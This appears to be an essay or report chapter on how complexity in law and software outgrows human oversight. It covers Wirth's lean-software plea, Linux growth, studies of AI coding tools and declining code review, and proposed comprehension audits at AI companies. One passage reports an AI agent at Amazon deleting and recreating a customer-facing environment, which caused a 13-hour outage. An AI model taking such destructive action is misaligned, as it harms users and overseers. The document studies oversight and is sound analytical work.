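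Germany has tried to reduce its stock of laws, with limited success. The number of federal acts rose from about 1,550 in 1994 to more than 1,800 in 2005, and the government then cut it back to about 1,550 by 2011. It then rose slowly to about 1,600 in 2018. Because the total text grew by more than half between 1994 and 2018, the average act must have become much longer.

This is a warning for "one in, two out" policies, which require officials to repeal two regulations for each new one. Officials can meet the target by repealing obsolete rules or merging several into one, without making the law any easier to follow. Procedural checks can be just as weak. Since 1998 Congress has required an analysis of the complexity of proposed tax laws, but Zelenak concludes that this has had little or no effect.

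People who complain about regulation may not know which rules they would cut. Kay (2018), in *The Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture*, recalls that financiers complained constantly about regulation during a review of UK share markets for the government, but tended to go silent when Kay asked which regulations to repeal. They may have objected to the total burden while finding most of the individual rules reasonable, or they may have already paid to comply and seen little benefit in another change.

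Shorter law is not always simpler. Cauble (2019) argues that reducing the costs of tax planning, compliance and enforcement often requires more law. Politicians often propose fewer tax brackets as a simplification. Looking up a tax rate is already easy, so the main effect, in Cauble's view, is to make the tax less progressive.

AI could help more directly with rules that depend on each other. Lawsky (2024) writes in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* that advances in language models and in programming languages designed for tax law have made it realistic to translate much of the law into formal logic. A computer can then test a statute for consistency and explain its results. If the translation is accurate, drafters could also use it to trace what a repeal would break, and so delete rules more precisely than the parties in Kawai and colleagues' model can. But Congress could use the same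 tools to write rules that only a computer can apply.

Taxpayers could gain from software that answers questions before they decide, instead of calculating the bill afterwards. In *Tax Complexity and Technology*, Walker (2022) expects such planning software to show people how a job, a house or a child would affect their taxes, even if they never understand the rules. Walker also sees a drawback, because people who notice a tax are more likely to change their behaviour to avoid it. Walker therefore recommends that the government provide or subsidise planning software for people on lower incomes, who often miss tax breaks meant for them, but not for the wealthy.

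## Software that grew as computers got faster

Early programmers had to fit their programs into a few thousand bytes of memory. Better chips removed that limit, much as tax software removed the need to keep tax calculations short enough to do by hand. Programs then grew enormously, and computer scientists were complaining about this long before AI began to write code.

### Wirth's plea

The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, argued in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that software had grown much faster than its usefulness. Around 1970, a text editor needed about 8,000 bytes of storage, and a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, fitted into 32 kilobytes. By 1995, editors were a hundred times larger and compilers took up megabytes, yet in his view they still did the same basic jobs. Intel's processors had become 335 times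 as powerful between 1978 and 1993, and he thought that only faster hardware made the new software usable.

Wirth's law, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, comes from this essay, although Wirth credited it to Martin Reiser. The essay contains no program timings, and Wirth concedes that such laws are "neither provable nor refutable".

Wirth thought haste was probably the main cause of software's growth. Vendors raced to be first on the market, and programmers patched weak designs instead of simplifying them. Vendors also accepted almost any feature that users wanted and sold all of them in one package, so customers paid for many they never used. Cheap memory and fast processors hid the resulting inefficiency. Wirth also suspected that vendors made products complex on purpose, because customers who cannot master a product keep paying for support, but the essay's only evidence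 for this is thick manuals and large support departments.

To show that the growth was avoidable, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht wrote an operating system called Oberon in three years. It took up less than 200 kilobytes, including an editor and a compiler, and all its source code fit in one book with an explanation. The basic system displayed only text, so it did less than its commercial rivals. Wirth's rule for such projects was that people should probably not build a system that no single person understands in significant detail. That rule is more directly relevant to oversight than the speed of software is.

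### Delays on the screen

*Computer latency* (Luu, 2017) supplies the timings that Wirth left out. Luu used a high-speed camera to measure how long computers took to show a character after someone pressed a key.

| Computer | Year | Clock speed | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 |
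| iMac G4 with OS 9 | 2002 | 800 MHz | 70 |
| iMac G4 with OS X | 2002 | 800 MHz | 120 |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 2,600 MHz | 100 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows | 2017 | 4,200 MHz | 200 |

The newest machine in the table had a clock about 4,000 times as fast as the Apple IIe's and took almost seven times as long to show a letter. Luu tested whatever machines were available, and one of the old ones, the Symbolics, was also slow. The two iMac results are more informative because only the software differs, and the newer operating system added 50 milliseconds. Ink & Switch, a research lab, thinks many people notice typing delays shorter than 100 milliseconds, so users can probably feel such differences.

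It is less clear that complexity used up the gain in processor speed. On a gaming computer from 2014, Luu changed only how often the screen refreshed, and the results roughly fit

delay = 36 ms + 2.5 × (time between refreshes)

At 60 refreshes a second, refreshes are 16.7 milliseconds apart, so the formula gives 78 milliseconds, close to the 80 Luu measured. The second term accounts for the time software holds each new image in a queue before the screen shows it. A faster processor does not make the next refresh come sooner, so much of the gain in processor speed could not have made typing more responsive.

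The queue adds complexity, but Luu argues that much of this complexity is useful. A modern operating system lets many programs share one screen, and the handoffs between them take time. Reducing the delay can also require more complexity. In a separate test of scrolling, a 2017 iPad Pro with a stylus responded in 30 milliseconds because its screen and software were elaborately engineered.

Web pages have grown along with connection speeds. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight* (2025) reports that the median home page on a mobile device grew from 845 kilobytes in July 2015 to 2.56 megabytes ten years later, roughly three times as much. (It also gives 2,362 kilobytes for 2025, which appears to be the 2024 figure.) Only 22 kilobytes were HTML, which holds the page's text and structure, while 632 were JavaScript, code that the visitor's device has to run. But page weight doesn't measure how fast pages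 load. The same organisation's *Web Almanac* (2025) describes improvements in web performance as "real, but uneven", which suggests that heavier pages have used up only part of the gain from faster connections.

### Forty-three million lines

The Linux kernel is the part of the Linux operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* (Leemhuis) reports that the kernel's source code doubled from 20 million lines in mid-2015 to 40 million in January 2025. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk, 2026) counted 43.2 million lines in a test version from June 2026, about 32.4 million of them code and most of the rest comments and blank lines.

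That version had about 563,000 more lines than the one before. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, seven people would have to read full-time through a ten-week release cycle just to keep up with the net growth. Following every change would be harder still, since the February 2026 release included 14,344 sets of changes from 2,141 developers (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). Compilers and storage can now handle a program of this size, but nobody could meet Wirth's standard of understanding it in detail.

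But there may be no need to. More than half of the code consists of drivers, which let the kernel work with particular devices. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone has 6.35 million lines, many of them tables that a program generated. Computers load most drivers only when they have the matching hardware, so someone auditing a single machine can ignore most of the code. Much of the growth came from supporting new devices, and that part is a change in B, the causes of complexity unrelated to analytic capability.

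### Lehman's laws

Manny Lehman, who began studying how programs change in the late 1960s, explained their growth without reference to faster hardware. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) gives the final, 1996 wording of his eight laws. The first law is that a program in use must keep changing or it becomes less satisfactory. The second is that its complexity rises as it changes unless someone works to reduce it. The sixth is that its functions must keep growing to satisfy users. The laws apply to programs that model part of the real world, such as a payroll system that has to follow changes in tax law, but not to programs with a fixed specification, such as one that sorts a list.

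Herraiz and colleagues compared nine studies of open-source software in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013). All nine supported the laws of continuing change and continuing growth, but eight at least partly rejected the law of increasing complexity. The ninth was a qualitative review. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) also found that almost all projects grow, though in bursts.

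Those rejections are weaker than they look. Several of the studies measured only size, and they counted accelerating growth as evidence against the law because they assumed that rising complexity would slow a program's growth. One study did measure complexity in Linux, by counting the independent paths through each function (cyclomatic complexity). The average fell because developers kept adding small, simple functions. If 100 functions have an average complexity of 8 and developers add 100 more with an average of 4, the overall average falls from 8 to 6 while the total rises from 800 to 1,200. The lower average helps someone repairing one function, but an auditor who has to read all the code has more complexity to work through.

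The words "unless someone works to reduce it" also make the second law hard to refute. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues studied twenty years of glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux systems use. The median length of its files, their stand-in for complexity, stopped growing in about 1998. Either the law failed or the developers were working to reduce complexity, and the data were not enough to tell which. Developers of the Mozilla web browser redesigned it so that its parts depended on each other less. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) notes that this interdependence stayed low even as the browser kept growing.

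OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts web traffic, gives a better idea of what such work costs. In April 2014 its users learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and private keys. More than a billion mobile devices contained OpenSSL, but the project had two main developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. New funding then paid for four full-time developers. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, found that when the developers began a major clean-up in February 2015, the code shrank by 11 per cent and its average cyclomatic complexity fell by 7 per cent. They deleted support for obsolete computers and insecure protocols. The code began growing again in 2016 as they added features, but its average complexity continued to fall until at least 2019. The team had known for years that the code was hard to maintain,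 but had lacked the people and money to fix it.

### Packages that nobody chose

A program's own source code is often a small part of what it runs. For example, a programmer who wants to draw a chart can use one command to fetch a charting package from a public registry through a package manager, a tool that downloads ready-made code. The charting package is a direct dependency. It needs other packages to handle dates and colours, so the package manager fetches those too, along with whatever they need. If a program imports three packages, each of them imports three others, and this continues for four levels, the program depends on 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 packages, of which the programmer chose three.

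*PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 Python packages and found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 indirect ones. The indirect figure counts a package once for each route that leads to it, so the number of different packages is lower. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), a tribute to Wirth, criticizes simple products that import 1,600 dependencies of unknown origin.

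Package managers probably encouraged this growth, because few people would install 120 packages by hand. Programmers' habits also matter. According to *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), projects on npm, the main JavaScript registry, have an average of 30.9 direct dependencies, compared with 13.7 for Rust and 4.2 for Python. All three languages have package managers and run on the same computers, but JavaScript programmers prefer many small packages that each do one thing.

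For an auditor, every one of these packages is code that could do harm. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) concluded that malicious code in a single npm package, or a single hijacked maintainer account, could affect thousands of packages. The set of packages a program uses can also change while its own code stays the same, because programmers often ask for any recent version of a package instead of a particular one. Automatic scanners warn about packages with known flaws, but developers surveyed for *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) complained that there were too many alerts to pick out the real threats.

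Counting dependencies overstates the problem in one respect. If ten thousand programs share one package, a single careful audit serves them all, whereas ten thousand home-made versions would each need their own. But it is hard to get anyone to do that shared audit, as OpenSSL's users discovered.

### What abstraction hides

Programmers manage large systems by dividing them into modules. Each module hides how it works and has an interface that describes what other code can use it to do. A program with 100 parts, any of which might affect any other, has 4,950 pairs to think about. If programmers group the parts into ten modules of ten that interact only through their interfaces, there are 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 in all. A well-divided program can therefore grow a great deal and still be easier to follow than a smaller, poorly divided one. Wirth agreed and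 built Oberon this way.

Abstraction helps an auditor less than it helps a programmer. Programmers using OpenSSL only needed to know how to request an encrypted connection, and those connections worked during the two years that the Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's code. Auditors look for behaviour that the interface does not describe, so they have to inspect the code behind it or trust someone who has.

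Safer programming languages can reduce how much code people need to read. Wirth's main advice was to use a language with strict types, in which the compiler rejects many mistakes before the program runs. Rust goes further and prevents ordinary code from reading memory outside its own data, the kind of error that caused Heartbleed. LWN (2026) reports that Linux developers stopped calling their use of Rust experimental in version 7.0. Two releases later, though, sk counted only about 114,000 lines of Rust in the kernel's 32.4 million lines of code. Most of the rest was in C, which Wirth criticised in 1995 for its weak type checking.

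### Slower but safer

Speed is a poor measure of oversight, though it matters to users. In *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019) ran 36 versions of the kernel, released over seven years, on the same server. Three-quarters of the basic operations they tested had become slower, many by at least 50 per cent. They traced the major slowdowns to 11 changes, including new features, configuration mistakes and protections against attack. Some of these protections stopped programs from exploiting processor flaws to read data they were not allowed to access. The kernel had got worse by Wirth's standard, but it was harder to attack.

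Some of the slowdown was avoidable. Ren and colleagues rewrote two of the security changes and removed most of the delay they caused without weakening the protection. Users could also turn off eight of the 11 changes through the kernel's settings.

Wirth's complaint about windows and icons is less convincing now for a similar reason. Graphical screens let many people use a computer without memorising commands, and some of the added code reads the screen aloud to blind users.

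The number of faults people find is a better measure, but it also needs care because, as Walden points out, a low count may only mean that nobody is looking. People reported about four flaws a year in OpenSSL before Heartbleed and 30 a year from 2014 to 2016. The code had not suddenly become worse, since only five of the 91 flaws from those three years were in code written after Heartbleed.

Faster computers did help find flaws. One method, fuzzing, runs a program repeatedly on random or malformed inputs to see whether it fails, so faster processors allow more attempts. Sixteen of OpenSSL's flaw reports up to 2019 include the method of discovery, which was fuzzing in every case. Fuzzing works on code that nobody has read, but maintainers can't use it to learn what the code is for or whether it is safe to delete.

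## AI-written code and the people who review it

Most software teams have a second programmer read each change before it becomes part of the program, a practice called code review. On GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which shows the lines to add or delete. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or approve the change, which someone then merges into the program. Reviewers look for mistakes, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists other purposes, such as sharing knowledge, training newcomers and keeping the team aware of what is changing. This takes concentration, so reviewers' attention limits how much code a team can check properly.

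At first, AI coding tools suggested the rest of a line as a programmer typed. Coding agents now edit many files, run tests and submit their own pull requests. Open-source projects keep a public record of every change and comment, so researchers can measure how the code changed after a project adopted AI and, to some extent, how reviewing changed.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Many projects store a file of instructions for Cursor alongside their code, and the date of the first such file shows roughly when they adopted it. The study matched 806 adopters with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same programming language and were similar in age, activity and recent growth. Most adopters were small, with a median of three contributors.

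The study compares how much the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if a measure rises by 50 per cent among adopters and by 15 per cent among similar projects over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption is an increase of about 30 per cent (1.50/1.15 ≈ 1.30). This assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Cursor. Nobody can test that directly, but their trends before adoption were similar.

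Two of the measures come from static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. The first is the number of warnings about likely bugs, security weaknesses and code that will be hard to maintain. Some warnings are false alarms, so He and colleagues treat the total as an estimate of how many potential problems someone would have to review. The second is cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. The score rises with each loop or branch, and rises faster when one is inside another.

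*Speed at the Cost of Quality* estimates that projects added 281 per cent more lines of code than expected in the first month, which it summarises as a three- to five-fold increase, and 48 per cent more in the second. There was no significant gain after that. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, averaging 30 per cent and 42 per cent respectively.

Most of this added complexity comes from the larger amount of code. When He and colleagues held code size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9 per cent. A project that grew equally fast without Cursor would therefore have had about as many warnings. The 9 per cent rise suggests that the agent's code was also somewhat more intricate, although the complexity measure was designed for human-written code and may penalise patterns that are easy for a machine to check.

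### Whether the debt ended the burst

Programmers call code that makes later work harder "technical debt". He and colleagues used a second statistical model to estimate how much it slows a project down. With other factors held constant, the number of lines added in the following month is proportional to

complexity^(−0.718)

The formula implies 39 per cent fewer lines if complexity doubles. The paper's text gives 64.5 per cent, but that appears to be the increase if complexity halves.

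A 42 per cent rise in complexity would reduce new lines of code by about 22 per cent. In the same model, adopting Cursor nearly triples new lines, and complexity would have to rise to more than four times its original level to cancel that gain. The added complexity therefore slows later work, but it cannot be the main reason the burst in output ended after two months. He and colleagues think it more likely that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. The gain in speed continued in months when developers were still editing Cursor's instructions.

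### Later agents

The adoptions in this study ran only to March 2025, which is a long time ago for AI coding tools. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to more autonomous agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Most of these adoptions took place between April and July 2025. They separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that already used an AI code editor. The table shows average effects after adoption.

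| Projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor adopters (He and colleagues) | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agent was the first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Already used an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | no significant change | no significant change | +43% |

Complexity rose by similar amounts in all three groups, even where an agent produced no lasting gain in speed. The evidence is weakest for projects that already used an AI editor, because there were only 117 of them and their complexity had started to rise relative to the comparison group two months before the first agent's pull request.

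Projects also differed widely from the average. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data to compare projects with and without stored instructions for their AI tools, such as coding standards or a rule to run certain checks before finishing. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53 per cent in those without instructions and by 27 per cent in those with them.

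The comparison does not show that the instructions caused the difference. If they did, teams could halve the added complexity with little effort, by writing a few pages. But teams that write instructions may be more careful, or may use better models. Fewer than 4 per cent of the projects with instructions had written them before they started using the agent, so some may have written them in response to problems. The result does fit the condition in Lehman's second law, that complexity rises unless someone works to reduce it.

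These studies provide unusually good evidence for the second test of absorption, that a new tool caused complexity to rise. They provide less evidence on the first test, because a tool that helps people write code does not necessarily help them review it, and none on the third, because warnings and complexity scores are not failures. The data also end in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. If they are right, AI may no longer be making code more intricate, though it is still increasing the volume.

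### Fewer comments for each line

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied code review. They compared pull requests from the first quarter of 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026, across 224 organisations that publish AI software. They identified AI-written changes by traces that coding tools leave, such as a signature in the description. About 17 per cent of pull requests had such traces by the end, which is a minimum because many tools leave none.

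The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, but the share of ordinary changes that another person reviewed rose only slightly, from about 77 to 79 per cent. The share was 71 per cent for changes with AI traces, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes.

The number of comments per line fell. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 46 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on ordinary changes as in early 2024, and 36 per cent as many on AI-assisted ones. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of declining attention. Their monthly figures can also be used to calculate what happened to the average reviewed change.

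| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI traces | June 2026, AI traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter on ordinary changes. Most of the decline in the headline rate comes from changes getting longer. Reviewers also wrote as many comments on an AI-assisted change as on an ordinary one, so they do not seem to have approved AI code without careful review.

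Longer changes may not always need more reading, because the line counts include generated files and code copied from elsewhere. A reviewer can reasonably skip a thousand lines of generated tables. But if the extra lines are ordinary code, a reviewer who makes the same number of comments is checking them less thoroughly.

Reviewers may also have left fewer comments because the code had fewer faults. The rise in complexity in 2025 is only weak evidence against this, because it mostly involved other projects and earlier tools.

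AI review is a more likely explanation for part of the decline. Bodkin and colleagues count only human comments, and many authors now have an AI model review a change before a person sees it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe AI reviews as a way to free people to focus on high-level concerns. However, 57 per cent said they now prioritise some concerns within a change over others, 38 per cent said they are selective about which comments they make, and 34 per cent said they set aside more time for review. These answers suggest reviewers are rationing their attention, though some of what they skip may be formatting that software can check just as well.

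The timing does not closely match the use of coding agents either. By October 2025, when few changes had AI traces, comments per thousand lines on ordinary changes had already fallen to 72 per cent of the earlier rate. Programmers may have been pasting in code from chatbots, which would leave no trace, or something unrelated to AI may have changed. Bodkin and colleagues have no data for the period in between.

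*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites two studies of how much attention AI-generated code receives. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. In the other study, many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. These findings can both be true if people work harder on the AI code they review but never look at a large share of it.

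Human review fell more clearly among the accounts that submit the most code. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in one quarter, which suggests automation. These accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5 to 15 per cent, while the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to a fifth. In projects that were active throughout, the reviewed share was 44 per cent in June 2026, so most of the fall comes from projects that were new or had been less active.

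For human reviewers working without AI, this is a case of overseers falling behind as builders get better tools, not of absorption. None of these studies measured how many faults now reach users, so they don't show whether the reviewers' own AI tools have made up the difference.

### Review as the bottleneck

Inside AI companies, the volume of code has grown faster. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day on review, reading eight times as much code at the same pace would take eight hours. Anthropic says that human review "has become a new bottleneck", and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

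A company can respond by writing less code, reading less of it or having AI read it. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check each proposed change. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real gain in oversight. The result would be more informative if it included the number of false alarms, because an engineer who has to dismiss fifty of them for each real bug may stop reading the reviewer's comments.

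Some staff have stopped reading most of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and another who says staff have no choice but to have one model read another's output. These are individual statements rather than survey results, and people who find the change striking are more likely to post about it.

*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's shopping business had a "trend of incidents", and that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which gives its most experienced engineers more to read. In a separate incident at its cloud business, engineers let an AI agent make changes to a system that customers used,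 and the agent deleted and recreated the whole environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Outages are an important outcome to measure, but without a count of incidents per change before and after Amazon adopted AI tools, these incidents do not show that AI made Amazon less reliable.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

In the simple model so far, AI raises analytic capability. But AI could also lower its users' capability if they stop practising the skills they need to check its work. Legibility would then fall even if the code became no more complex.

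In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment on 52 programmers. They all knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package for running several operations at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

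According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which a reviewer has to do, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the other group learned more about errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them alone.

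How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four who simply had it write the code finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may already have been better programmers or more curious.

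The experiment covers about an hour with one unfamiliar package, so it does not show that experienced reviewers lose skills over years. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to AI raised scores on a later test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. The paper also cites trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help made later unaided performance worse, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. A company that measures staff by how much code they merge is encouraging them to ask for solutions.

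### Questioning the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question people at leading AI companies about work they have approved. AI now writes much of the code these companies use to build their next AI systems. If nobody understands that code, its faults may end up in a trained model, where they are expensive to correct and may be hard to detect.

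An audit covers a contribution, a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a new training method or a completed experiment. A contribution may consist of hundreds of changes. Auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice with the people responsible for it. The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to answer questions for them.

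Every important question about the design, the code or the way the team worked needs an adequate answer from at least one person. This is weaker than Wirth's rule that people should not build a system that no single person understands, because the understanding can be spread over a team. Staff need a good general knowledge of the results, but they do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably.

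A fictional example in the paper shows how a team might fail. The team has built a tool that tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Its leader explains the design well and says that the tool leaves out tests that stopped early. When a colleague is asked to show where it does this, he or she finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests, so a version whose test stopped early could have won. Nobody knows whether that has happened. Every change had passed review, and all the usual measures looked healthy.

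If a team fails, the company has to stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even internally, until the team corrects the problem and shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. They also apply if the meeting is not held in time, so a team gains nothing by delaying it.

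### How many audits are enough

Auditors could examine only a sample of contributions. If a share f of them would fail and the auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate f of 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. The table shows how many audits are needed at other failure rates.

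| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula does not include the total number of contributions, so seventeen audits are as informative about a company that produces 20,000 contributions as about one that produces 200. More volume therefore would not overwhelm the auditors the way it overwhelms people who try to read every change. Larger or more complex contributions would still make each audit harder to prepare.

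The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the share of audits that reveal a failure falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, and 17 audits give a 90 per cent chance of finding one. More importantly, random sampling can detect a general loss of understanding but will probably miss a rare danger. If one contribution in a thousand contains something harmful that nobody understands, 17 random audits have less than a 2 per cent chance of including such a contribution. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose some contributions by risk, using warning signs such as a sudden rise in a team's output.

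Audits could also discourage complexity, somewhat as New York's toll discourages driving. If a failed audit stops a release, teams have a reason to keep their work simple enough to explain, even when an AI model could handle something more complicated.

### Objections and replies

Staff might study the code just before the meeting, or learn answers that an AI model wrote. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and follow-up questions to expose this, and on a rule that a failure must not harm anyone's career. They want auditors to grade what people understood when they approved the work. That seems hard to establish weeks later, particularly if the team kept few written records. Some cramming may be harmless, since a team that studied its code the night before at least understands it now.

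Auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or gives them access to its models. The paper proposes that governments require audits and that companies not choose their own auditors. A legal requirement would also ease competitive pressure, because a company that pauses a release on its own may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither agreement includes testing what staff understand.

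A more basic objection is that human understanding may not be worth the delay. If AI reviewers catch more faults than people, a company might become safer by spending more on AI review. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, so people should understand the work until someone does. That reply is reasonable while mistakes in AI development could be severe and hard to reverse. It is less convincing for a shopping website, where a company can compare the two approaches by counting outages.

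Engineers can also understand their work and still use poor judgement. In another of the paper's fictional examples, an engineer dismisses a strange test result for poor reasons but passes the audit, because the engineer can explain what happened and admits the weakness when questioned. The auditors recommend better practice but do not stop the release. Audits would therefore have to supplement ordinary checks of the work, not replace them.

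No company has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of real-world experience". They propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company, excluding the time to introduce the auditors to the company and its systems. Failures would have no binding consequences. One aim is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90 per cent of the time.

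If the pilot found no failures, staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions. The pilot could not be used to determine which, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. To help find out, a company could secretly include a few teams that had been briefed on code they had never worked on and see whether the auditors failed them.

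## AI searches for security flaws

Code review covers changes that programmers have just written. Security researchers also search code that people have used for years, looking for flaws that could let an attacker steal data or take control of a computer. AI now does much of this searching.

Searching old code doesn't add to it, so better search tools should leave its complexity unchanged, much as better weather forecasts don't change the weather. The absorption rate for old code should therefore be close to 0. The gain could still disappear elsewhere, because AI also speeds up the writing of new code and somebody has to deal with whatever the tools find.

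### From mistake to repair

A security flaw begins when a programmer makes a mistake that nobody notices in review or testing. Someone then has to find it, report it to the program's maintainers and convince them that it is real. The maintainers write a fix and release it, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Users are safe from the flaw only after they install the new version.

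The best public record of this process comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations, in devices from phones to fridges, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven maintainers who received three or four reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report could take several days, and most reports did not describe a real security flaw. When one did, the team agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) with the reporter and wrote a patch.

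Finding flaws used to take far longer than any other stage. Stenberg traces each confirmed flaw in curl back to the change that introduced it. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) reports that half of the first 161 had been in the code for more than seven years before anyone found them.

### A stock of flaws

The number of flaws in a program changes from month to month as follows:

flaws next month = flaws now + newly written − fixed

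If a program had 1,000 flaws and its programmers added 50 and fixed 80 each month, the flaws would be gone in about 33 months. If faster coding tripled the additions to 150 a month and the team still fixed 80, the number of flaws would instead grow by 70 a month.

The number of fixes probably won't stay at 80 as flaws become rarer and harder to find. If the team instead finds and fixes a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, the number remaining never reaches zero. It settles at the number of new flaws a month divided by the share fixed, because at that level fixes equal new flaws.

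| New flaws a month | Share fixed each month | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 625 |
| 50 | 16% | 313 |
| 150 | 8% | 1,875 |
| 150 | 24% | 625 |

In the last row, AI has tripled both the rate of new flaws and the rate of repair, so users are exactly as exposed as in the first row. The share of flaws that get fixed also depends on every stage of the process, so a tool that finds 300 flaws a month does little good if maintainers can deal with only 80.

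### DARPA's contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real C and Java programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. The organisers planted flaws in these programs, so they could count how many the systems missed, a number nobody knows in an ordinary audit.

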